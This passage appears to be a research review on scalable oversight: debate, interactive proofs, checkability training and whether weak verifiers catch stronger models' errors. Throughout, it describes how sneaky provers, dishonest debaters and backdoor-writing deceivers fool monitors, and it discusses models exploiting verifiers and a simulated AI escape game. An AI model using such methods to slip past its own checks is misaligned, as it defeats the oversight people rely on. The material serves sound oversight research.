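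Hammond and Adam-Day therefore propose a game that scores the players on the problems where the verifier does worst, and lets the verifier ask questions over many rounds. They prove that if a valid proof system exists, and the verifier chooses its strategy first, the game's approximate equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems. They call this protocol nip, for neural interactive proof. A second version, mnip, has two provers that can't talk to each other during questioning, so the verifier can cross-examine them. In theory, this lets it check a still larger class of problems.

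Hammond and Adam-Day first compared the protocols on a task similar to the old example of telling two networks apart. The verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten dots were the same apart from their labels, and it was made too weak to do this reliably alone. With nip, it learned to classify the networks almost perfectly. Debate, mnip and the 2021 game brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple questioning strategy of picking a random dot in one network and asking the prover for its match in the other. The verifier can't do this in the 2021 game, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. Questioning helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task itself, as supporters of this approach would hope.

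The second task was to decide whether a Python program met a written specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day trained both models on their own earlier conversations over eight rounds. All the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip improved accuracy the most, by about 11%. To measure worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each problem ten times and counted the problems the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best.

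Part of the gain in accuracy came from a weakness in the training method. The lone verifier learned only from conversations in which it had been right, which reinforced its early tendency to reject programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose a lot, while the average accuracy of the other protocols changed little. Worst-case results improved for every protocol, and debate did particularly well. The experiments did not use reinforcement learning on the code task, so they provide little evidence about how well these protocols would work against a prover under sustained pressure to exploit the verifier.

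### Arguments in which nobody can find the error

Debate relies on the honest side knowing where the other side's argument goes wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the honest side doesn't know this. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that must contain an error, although neither debater can say where.

For example, long before anyone factored the number RSA-260, a quick test could show that it wasn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater had claimed that it was prime because it had no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The honest debater would have known that one of these statements was false, but not which. If it had guessed which half to challenge at each split, after ten splits it would have had only about a one in a thousand chance of still being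 in the range that contained the smaller factor. The judge would most likely have ended up checking a true statement, and the dishonest debater would have won. Here the judge could have run the quick test itself, but many arguments have no such shortcut.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. It can produce the argument with little computation, while refuting it may require more computation than anyone has. A more capable honest debater wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a more capable opponent could write an argument that is harder to refute.

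*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes what the honest side has to do. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, without having to identify a false one. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there until the judge can settle the question.

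Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of RSA-260 into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. The estimator can assign each range a 99.9% chance of being empty, which is consistent with a divisor in one of them. If the prover can't locate the divisor, it can't identify a range where this estimate is wrong. The estimator can therefore reject the overall claim without finding the error.

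However, the same move could defeat an honest prover. If a true claim depends on 1,000 smaller claims, all of them true, a dishonest estimator can rate each one at 99.9%. If the claims were independent, these ratings would imply a 37% chance that all 1,000 are true, and the prover may be unable to show that the right figure is 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds if the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. They also assume that the judge answers the final small questions correctly.

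The first assumption excludes many ordinary proofs, in which a single bad step ruins the conclusion. Arguments that draw on several separate lines of evidence are more likely to qualify. We don't know how many important questions have stable arguments, and the theory can't establish whether training would lead real models to play the game well.

### Questioning by a frozen language model

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested multi-round questioning with ordinary language models, without training them for it. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five small claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the claim it finds most doubtful, and the prover must then defend that claim or change its answer. An attempt ends in rejection if the verifier reaches no verdict within 12 turns. Sedoc and colleagues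 treated an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

The questions were graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. The table gives results for two pairs of models. The last two columns, calculated from the other figures, show T, the share of correct answers that passed, and F, the share of incorrect answers that passed.

| Prover and verifier | Answers that passed | Passing answers that were correct | Other answers that were correct | T | F |
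|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | about 54% | about 84% | about 54% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | about 54% | about 5% |

GPT-5.4-mini let through very few errors but rejected almost half of the correct answers. Haiku let through more than half of Sonnet's mistakes. In the later experiment by Zhang and colleagues, however, Haiku accepted only 6.1% of the wrong answers that Sonnet was instructed to defend. This is probably because Sonnet's instructions applied to every question, including many that Haiku could answer itself. Sonnet's unprompted mistakes occur on questions that are hard for it, and most of those are probably hard for Haiku too. A test with planted errors can therefore make a verifier look much more reliable than it is on the errors its prover makes without such instructions.

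On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set of expert questions, the method sometimes failed completely. With the weaker pairs of models, the answers that passed could be no more accurate than the others, or even less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that lacked the knowledge to judge the claims. Breaking an argument into short claims doesn't help a verifier judge a claim about an obscure chemical reaction if it doesn't know the chemistry.

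### The steps still have to be checkable

Human judges have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Formal analyses of debate mostly avoid this problem by assumption. Zhang and colleagues note that some treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct, so the human can't be wrong. Their own guarantees allow for human mistakes, but someone has to supply a limit on how often these occur. That may be possible for random checks on a schedule, but nobody knows how to prove such a limit for a language model judging a step in a medical or legal argument.

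High average accuracy on single steps would not be enough either. A judge that is correct on 99% of steps would still misjudge about ten steps in a 1,024-step argument. A dishonest debater that knows the judge's weaknesses can put its error in one of those steps. Even if the honest debater narrows the dispute to that exact step, the judge will get it wrong.

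## Whether errors get harder to catch as the capability gap widens

Apart from formal proof, every approach described so far relies on a model or a person to judge some part of the prover's work. Pessimists expect the judge to miss a growing share of the errors as the prover improves. People who favour adversarial training or regular retraining can accept some decline in the share of errors caught, but their methods work only if a small model can learn to recognise the remaining errors.

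### One verifier and fifteen provers

The most direct test keeps the verifier the same and changes the model that wrote the solutions. Zhou and colleagues did this with 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote solutions and judged those of all 15. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, such as whether a conclusion follows from a passage. Every problem had a known answer, which the verifiers did not see.

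A strong prover makes fewer mistakes than a weak one and tends to make them on harder problems, so comparing their true negative rates across all problems would be unfair. Zhou and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions where possible, and compared true negative rates only on problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. They drew one incorrect solution per problem from each model, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

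In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is smaller than Qwen2.5-72B but better at solving problems, so the gap is in skill rather than size. Verifiers handled correct solutions much better. Most accepted more than 70% of them, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest provers.

The decline in error detection appeared in all three subjects and with nearly every verifier. It also appeared when Zhou and colleagues added a model with 235 billion parameters, used verifiers that reason at length, or changed the verifier's instructions.

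The fall from 68% to 17% may overstate the effect of the prover's skill. The verifier and the stronger prover both belong to the Qwen family, so they may miss the same errors. Wrong answer keys could also contribute. Even the best models seem to fail a problem whose key is wrong, so the comparison is likely to include such problems. The verifier may then be right to accept a strong prover's solution that the key marks as incorrect. Zhou and colleagues rechecked answers that might have differed from the key only in form, but this would not reveal a wrong key. Neither shared errors nor wrong keys easily explain why so many different verifiers did worse on stronger provers.

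### Why stronger provers' mistakes get through

Zhou and colleagues think that weak provers make errors that are easy to spot. They used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 incorrect solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. The more capable the prover, the fewer of its incorrect solutions had such flaws.

In one problem, Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Both pick 2 in one of the 36 cases, and both pick odd primes in 25, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but also counted the ten with an odd sum, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the right answer.

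GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2. Its answer was 25/36, and its steps after that mistake were consistent. The same verifier accepted this solution and repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd.

The verifier could solve the problem, as its verdict on Llama's solution showed, but it followed GPT-4o's reasoning instead of working the problem out itself. One of the alternative sets of instructions told the verifier to solve each problem before judging the solution, but the true negative rate still fell as provers got stronger.

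### Harder problems and stronger verifiers

Problem difficulty had a different effect from prover strength. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a problem, then divided the problems into quarters. On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct solutions, but the share of incorrect solutions they caught showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. The exception was verifiers that reasoned at length, which also caught fewer errors on harder problems.

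Verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the prover's. This fails when they can't solve the problem themselves. In one case, GPT-4o rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. On the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake.

A verifier that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than a coin toss on hard multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the incorrect ones, because the prover makes the same wrong choice about half the time. Its average accuracy over correct and incorrect answers is about 25%.

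A stronger verifier helped little on hard problems. On mathematics problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. As verifiers, both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of about 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even Qwen3-32B couldn't solve these problems reliably enough to judge other solutions well. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy closely tracked the verifier's ability to solve them.

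When the prover was strong, GPT-4o was also little better as a verifier than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest prover, both rejected fewer than half of the incorrect answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected slightly more than GPT-4o.

### How much checking adds

A lower true negative rate doesn't necessarily make the accepted answers worse, because a stronger prover also makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers whoever wrote them. A weaker prover is right 60% of the time, and the verifier catches 68% of its errors. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

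0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.32) = 82%.

A stronger prover is right 90% of the time, and the verifier catches 17% of its errors. The share is now

0.90 × 0.95 / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.83) = 91%.

The accepted answers are better, but checking now adds about 1 percentage point instead of 22. Part of this drop was unavoidable, since a prover that is right 90% of the time leaves at most 10 points to gain. The rest comes from the verifier catching a smaller share of errors. The last column of the table separates the two causes by showing the result for the stronger prover with a verifier that still catches 68% of errors.

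| | Weaker prover | Stronger prover | Stronger prover, detection unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover's accuracy | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors the verifier catches | 68% | 17% | 68% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Gain from checking | 22 points | 1 point | 6 points |

The gain therefore shrinks mostly because the prover makes fewer errors to remove. The decline in detection accounts for the drop from 6 points to 1, which matters a lot to a developer who needs to remove the last few errors.

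The verifier's rejections also become less useful. Out of 1,000 answers from the stronger prover, it rejects 45 correct ones and only 17 incorrect ones. If a developer sent every rejected answer to an expert, nearly three in four would be correct.

The 60%, 90% and 95% in this example are assumptions, but Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in practice. On one set of moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points because the filter helped the weaker prover more. Qwen3-4B was already right 93.8% of the time on the same problems, and filtering raised its accuracy by only 1.6 points.

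### Training verifiers of different sizes

None of these verifiers had been trained against the provers they judged. Kirchner and colleagues examined whether the capability gap matters when verifiers are trained that way. They repeated checkability training with verifiers of several sizes and kept the prover the same size.

Verifier size made little difference to training when the verifier was pretrained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier at a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions became incoherent. In one problem, where the correct answer was that Shawna's father is 45, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce some useful notation, then started counting dollars and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

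When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may have been unable to do the task. They think the sneaky prover can predict the verifier's mistakes more easily when the two models are very similar. But they caution that poor settings could explain both failures, because they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used the same mixture for every other size.

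They saw a similar pattern when they removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier. Verifiers with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited most from repeated rounds, while smaller ones and the one the same size as the prover benefited less. Here too, they had tuned the mixture at only one size.

Other evidence supports the idea that similar models share mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each prover's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors. A verifier that accepts 30% of other models' errors would therefore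 accept between about 50% and 79% of comparable errors of its own.

How small a verifier can be probably depends more on its own ability than on how much larger the prover is. In a preliminary experiment, Kim and Lee used a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters and found that solutions became little more readable, even though the prover had only 14 times as many parameters. Kirchner and colleagues succeeded with much larger gaps. A verifier with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute may be good enough to check grade-school mathematics but far too weak to check research-level proofs.

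Kirchner and colleagues also widened the gap by shrinking the verifier, whereas developers mostly face a prover that keeps growing. Their results show that adversarial training can work across a very large gap on easy problems, but they don't show whether it still works when the same verifier has to judge a prover that solves much harder problems.

### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker model would successfully oversee a stronger one that was trying to deceive it. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has a rating of G and the deceiver a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

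1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

A model can be good at many tasks but poor at spotting deception, so Engels and colleagues gave each model several ratings. For general ability, they used Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. They then had the models play four games against each other, and rated each model separately as an overseer and as a deceiver in each game.

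They connected these ratings by assuming that skill at a game stays flat until a model has enough general ability to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. The slope of the rising part shows how much skill a model gains in each role as its general ability increases.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
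|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | Deceiver | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Overseer | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap is a difference in general ability. The success rates are calculated from the fitted lines and assume that developers can bridge the gap in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 70% chance each succeed together 49% of the time. The table gives the rate for the best number of stages, and the rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

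*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a fixed capability gap, at 51.7%. But a judge picking a side at random would be right 50% of the time, so this is barely better than chance. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

The low rates also reflect the rules of each game. In Wargames, Gemini 2.0 Flash, another model, narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. Stronger deceivers did hardly any better than weaker ones in that game, so the 9.4% doesn't mean that deception improves quickly with ability.

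Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to ordinary verification, and its results partly contradict Zhou and colleagues. Stronger deceivers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors written by stronger models were no more likely to fool the overseer than those written by weaker ones.

A model can locate a flaw it was told to add, but its ordinary mistakes are ones it failed to detect. This may explain the difference and would fit the earlier finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 caught planted errors much more often than unprompted ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues for this reason that developers should test a verifier on errors from the prover it checks, not on synthetic errors or another model's errors.

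Planted deception can become harder to catch as agents get larger, though. *FormalJudge* (2026) used four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, both as judges and as agents whose records contained deception, and tested every pairing. Judges that relied on reading the record became less accurate as the agents got larger, and the smaller judges did worst. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not consistently help. When they used formal checks, accuracy stayed above 90% for every size of agent. All the models came from one family, so differences between developers can't explain the decline.

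### Tests with newer models

Most of the models that Zhou et al. and Engels et al. tested are now well behind the best available. *AdvancedMathBench* tested 11 newer models as verifiers on 888 model-written proofs that experts had graded. The table gives the verification results for five of them, along with the share of undergraduate problems each model could prove.

| Verifier | Problems it could prove | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
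|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

The researchers chose proofs on which a smaller model's verdicts were inconsistent, so these rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 was no better than gpt-oss-120b at rejecting flawed proofs, though it could prove nearly three times as many problems.

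Across all 11 models, better provers tended to reject more flawed proofs, with a correlation of 0.78 on 31 doctoral-level problems. But they also tended to reject more correct proofs, so some may just have been stricter. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 proofs, 94 of them over harmless omissions, unusual notation or similar details.

The benchmark also provides limited evidence that stronger provers make fewer slips along the way, which would help explain why their errors escape notice. GPT-5.5 failed on 94 proofs, and Intern-S2-Preview, a model with 35 billion parameters, failed on 177. Faulty reasoning caused 26 of GPT-5.5's failures and 81 of the smaller model's, while incomplete or badly connected arguments caused 2 and 18, respectively. The two models chose a wrong overall approach about equally often, 41 and 48 times.

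When both models acted as verifiers, however, most of the flaws they missed were faulty reasoning or incomplete arguments, and few were wrong approaches. If that held for proofs in general, a strong prover's errors might be easier to catch in one respect. It is hard to tell without knowing how common each kind of flaw was in the proofs the models judged.

Training could compensate for a verifier's small size. After training on about 2,000 expert assessments and 1,200 repaired proofs, Intern-S2-Preview was tested on 94 proofs it hadn't seen. It rejected 77.0% of the flawed proofs, up from 51.6% before training, and accepted 81.4% of the correct ones. GPT-5.5 rejected slightly more of the flawed proofs (80.0%) but accepted only 63.2% of the correct ones. When the smaller model had to approve a proof eight times before accepting it, it rejected 85.0% of the flawed proofs and still accepted 79.4%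 of the correct ones. The training data included other proofs of problems from the same benchmark, so the model may do less well on unfamiliar problems.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, argue that small models already have much of the ability needed to check proofs. On olympiad-level proofs, four open models came within about 10 percentage points of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in balanced accuracy. The small models wrongly rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often than the large models, but accepted flawed ones 13.3 points more often. They were also up to 25 points less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row.

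The small models often repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved the proof, as Qwen2.5-72B had done with GPT-4o's solution about primes. They also made up missing arguments instead of objecting to the gaps. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for instructions that would prevent these mistakes. Under one set, the model had to repair the proof and reject it if any repairs were needed. Across 12 sets of instructions, gpt-oss-120b found all but a few of 140 known errors at least once, although some sets were so strict that the model rejected more than a third of correct proofs.

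A more balanced combination accepted a proof if at least eight of 12 verdicts were favourable. On one collection of proofs, it raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the much larger models. This weakens the claim that small models miss errors because they can't understand the mathematics. But Naik and colleagues did not vary the strength of the prover, so their method might still catch fewer errors as provers improve.

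According to Sedoc and colleagues, weak verifiers lacked the knowledge they needed on Humanity's Last Exam, and better instructions can't supply it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers that passed were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, the answers that passed were right 59.0% of the time, 27.9 points more often than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all, which tended to be the hardest.

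These two pairs differ in how capable both models are, as well as in the gap between them. A more controlled comparison kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover and used easier graduate-level science questions. Answers that passed were right 97.3% of the time whether the verifier was the small Gemini Flash-Lite or the much stronger GPT-5.5-pro. But answers that did not pass were right 90.7% of the time with the small verifier and 80.0% with the strong one, so failing to pass the strong verifier was a better sign of an error.

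### Missing errors and rewarding them

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of a strong prover's ordinary mistakes. Their results do not show whether stronger provers learn to exploit verifiers more, because the provers they tested had never trained against the verifiers that judged them. In the rubric experiments described earlier, provers of three sizes exploited the same verifier at similar rates.

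Missed errors would weaken training even if the prover never learned to trigger them. J is the share of the learning signal that survives random verifier errors. With the rates in the worked example, it is 0.63 for the weaker prover and 0.12 for the stronger one, so the same verifier would provide about a fifth as much learning signal when the prover's remaining errors are hardest to find.

Training a prover against a verifier could make errors harder to catch by rewarding the ones the verifier misses. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a frozen model that scored reasoning steps became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. They suspect that tests on fixed answers understate how many exploitable errors a prover will find, but note that nobody has measured this directly during training.

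Checkability training could instead reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues' provers were not rewarded for writing solutions that a weaker model could follow, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover was. To test whether this helps, researchers could train provers of increasing strength to write for the same small verifier, then measure how many of their honest mistakes it catches.

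## What repeated adversarial rounds do to a verifier

Repeated rounds of checkability training can keep a small verifier reliable only if they teach it to recognise correct solutions, because the next prover can fool a verifier that recognises only past exploits by finding a new one.

Training can go wrong in three ways. A verifier may learn each prover's writing style instead of checking the mathematics. It may stop rejecting old exploits as it learns to reject new ones. The two models may also repeat a cycle in which the same few exploits work again every few rounds.

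### Judging solutions by their style

Suppose the helpful prover's solutions are 95% correct, the sneaky prover's are 95% incorrect, and the verifier trains on 1,000 from each. Suppose also that the helpful prover numbers its steps and the sneaky prover doesn't. A verifier that ignores the mathematics and accepts any solution with numbered steps would get these results:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
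|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | 950 | 50 |
| Solution is incorrect | 50 | 950 |

This verifier is right 95% of the time and has a false positive rate of only 5%, yet it would accept every wrong answer written with numbered steps. Balancing the number of correct and incorrect solutions in the training set doesn't prevent this, because the two are already equal.

The verifier would be no better at checking the helpful prover, the only one a developer would deploy. That prover numbers the steps in all its solutions, so the verifier would accept the 5% that are wrong along with the rest. Balancing correct and incorrect solutions separately for each prover would stop numbered steps from predicting correctness. But the helpful prover wrote only 50 wrong solutions and the sneaky prover only 50 right ones, so the balanced set would keep just 200 of the 2,000 solutions.

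More rounds could also remove a verifier's bias towards a surface feature. If the verifier favours numbered steps, the next sneaky prover can earn more reward by numbering its steps too. The next verifier then trains on many wrong solutions with numbered steps and has to learn a better way to tell them from correct ones.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether their provers' styles converged in this way. Every 400 steps, they trained a very small classifier to tell the helpful role's solutions from the sneaky role's. They measured how often it picked out the helpful solution from a random pair, one from each role. By the end of the first round the classifier was right nearly 100% of the time, but throughout the last round it stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

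Simple clues therefore gave the sneaky role away at first but not later, which is what the optimists would hope for. A larger verifier might still find stylistic clues that such a small classifier misses. The sneaky role also took longer to become mostly wrong in later rounds, so for part of the last round both roles were probably writing mostly correct solutions, which would have been hard to tell apart anyway.

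### A stricter reward that worked worse

The main reward in these experiments prioritized convincing the verifier over fitting the role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter reward that reversed this priority. A solution that fit the role earned the verifier's score, and any other solution earned −2, which was lower than almost any score the verifier gave.

In the earlier batch of four solutions, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the two correct solutions would now earn 1 and −1 in the helpful role, and the two incorrect ones would earn −2 each. Each correct solution would then earn more than either incorrect one, which is closer to what the theorem about this game requires.

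It nevertheless trained a less robust verifier. The number of steps the sneaky role needed to fool the verifier fell between round 1 and round 3, and did not start rising again until round 5. The small classifier could easily tell the two roles apart throughout.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier learned the styles rather than what makes a solution correct. This fits how the sneaky role improved under the stricter reward, where it quickly learned to write wrong solutions but only slowly learned to make them convincing. The main reward gives −1 to every solution with a below-average score, so the sneaky role has to write solutions that resemble those the verifier scores highly before it is rewarded for being wrong.

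The evidence for this explanation is limited because it comes from comparing two rewards that also differ in other ways. Kirchner and colleagues also tuned their mixture of old and new solutions for the main reward, and the stricter reward may have needed different settings or more rounds.

### Attacks the verifier did not train on

Attacking a verifier in new ways is a better test of what it has learned. Kirchner and colleagues trained three kinds of separate attackers against verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training. Two kinds were sneaky provers, one trained with the main reward and the other with the stricter one. The third had no role and earned reward only for a high score from the verifier. The attackers needed more steps against later verifiers.

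A sneaky attacker succeeded when 95% of its solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third kind succeeded when its accuracy fell below 20%, because by then its scores came mostly from wrong solutions.

After round 0, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted every attack for the full 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth could still be fooled until round 4, both by sneaky attackers with the main reward and by attackers rewarded only for the score. Larger verifiers were therefore much harder to fool, even though verifier size had little effect on the course of training.

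This is the best evidence that the verifier learned to resist more than the last round's exploits, because two of the three attacks used rewards that the training rounds had not. But all the attackers came from the same model family and worked on the same kind of problem, so they may have tried similar exploits.

Robustness carried over less well in the runs mentioned earlier, in which Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles during the training rounds as well. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. The next verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions from the whole phase. Provers generally took longer to fall below 20% as the rounds went on, although the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute lost some robustness in later rounds.

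Verifiers from later rounds were sometimes, but not always, harder for sneaky provers to fool. Training a verifier against provers that were only trying to get a high score did not reliably protect it from provers rewarded for being wrong. The range of attacks a verifier can resist therefore seems to depend on which provers it is trained against.

### Forgetting old exploits

A neural network that trains only on new examples often gets worse at handling old ones. Kirchner and colleagues use a mixture of old and new solutions, which guards against this. Each verifier restarts from its original weights, so it can't inherit a shortcut from the previous one, but it also gets no training on an old exploit unless the mixture still contains examples of it.

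Each old exploit makes up a smaller share of the training mixture as the rounds go on, because the total number of solutions stays the same. With equal shares and eight sets of provers, each set supplies 12.5% of the mixture. Kim and Lee also restart their models and keep old solutions, but they give each round's solutions twice the weight of the previous round's. With eight sets, the newest would supply about half of the mixture and the oldest 0.4%. This concentrates training on current exploits but may leave too few examples of the earliest ones.

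Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture for their smaller main verifier by testing whether robustness rose over the rounds. The rise they report at that size is therefore partly a result of how they chose the settings, so the results for larger verifiers are stronger evidence.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows why a verifier may need old examples. It considers tasks where an answer must meet two conditions and a separate verifier checks one of them. In one experiment with grade-school math problems, the share of answers in the required format rose from 42% to 98% during training. A format checker retrained only on the improved prover's answers would get almost no examples of format errors, so it could lose the ability to recognise them. Accurate labels wouldn't help, because the errors would be missing from the data.

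On a benchmark that uses heart recordings, retraining a verifier on the latest outputs, labelled for overall success, made it worse at recognising when outputs elsewhere violated the condition it checks. This effect has been called the refresh trap. It appeared in every paired comparison, and the outputs that the retrained verifier helped to select broke the condition more often. The verifier also became worse at judging a model whose outputs it hadn't trained on. Deliberately keeping old failures in the training data prevented the effect.

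Training a verifier only on old examples is not enough either. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to write programs and to judge them. One version learned to judge using programs the model had written before training began, and another using programs from the current stage of training. When each model chose among its own programs, the second version did better on all three coding benchmarks.

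### Going round in circles

A verifier may be too small to guard against every known exploit at once, even if it is trained on all of them. Suppose a prover can hide a mistake either in the arithmetic or in the interpretation of the problem, and the verifier has room to learn only one kind of check. After a round of arithmetic mistakes, it learns to check arithmetic. The prover switches to misinterpreting the problem, the verifier learns to check interpretation instead, and the prover switches back. After 100 rounds the verifier is no sounder than after one. Training on old examples might stop the switching, but the verifier would still miss one kind of mistake.

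If training were cycling, some later verifiers should be easier to fool than earlier ones. With the main reward, the number of steps attackers needed to fool the verifier generally rose over five rounds, which is evidence against cycling over those rounds. The fall between rounds 1 and 3 under the stricter reward could reflect forgetting, cycling or reliance on style. Testing every verifier on sneaky solutions from all the earlier rounds would help distinguish these explanations.

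Research on attacks against AI systems already uses a test like this. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one model to attack others and tests attackers against defenders from earlier and later in training. It also uses many defenders at once to keep the attacker from settling on a single strong attack.

### When one model plays both roles

Kirchner and colleagues used separate models for the prover and the verifier. Several 2026 studies trained one model in both roles, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did in part. This avoids running a second model but allows some new kinds of failure.

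A verifier can start to accept almost everything. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. The model judged its own responses against a checklist. Its reward depended on the share of items it approved. Over 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check such instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to the verifier approving almost every item.

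With a separate verifier, a prover can raise its reward only by changing its answers. When the two roles share weights, an update can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient. The shared model is also likely to be overconfident about the kinds of response it most readily generates, which are the ones it judges most often.

To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues trained the verifier on examples with known labels. They added some of the model's own recent responses, but used only the items on which repeated verdicts were clear enough. They also took several votes on each item and penalised yes votes on disputed items when the response had failed the checklist as a whole.

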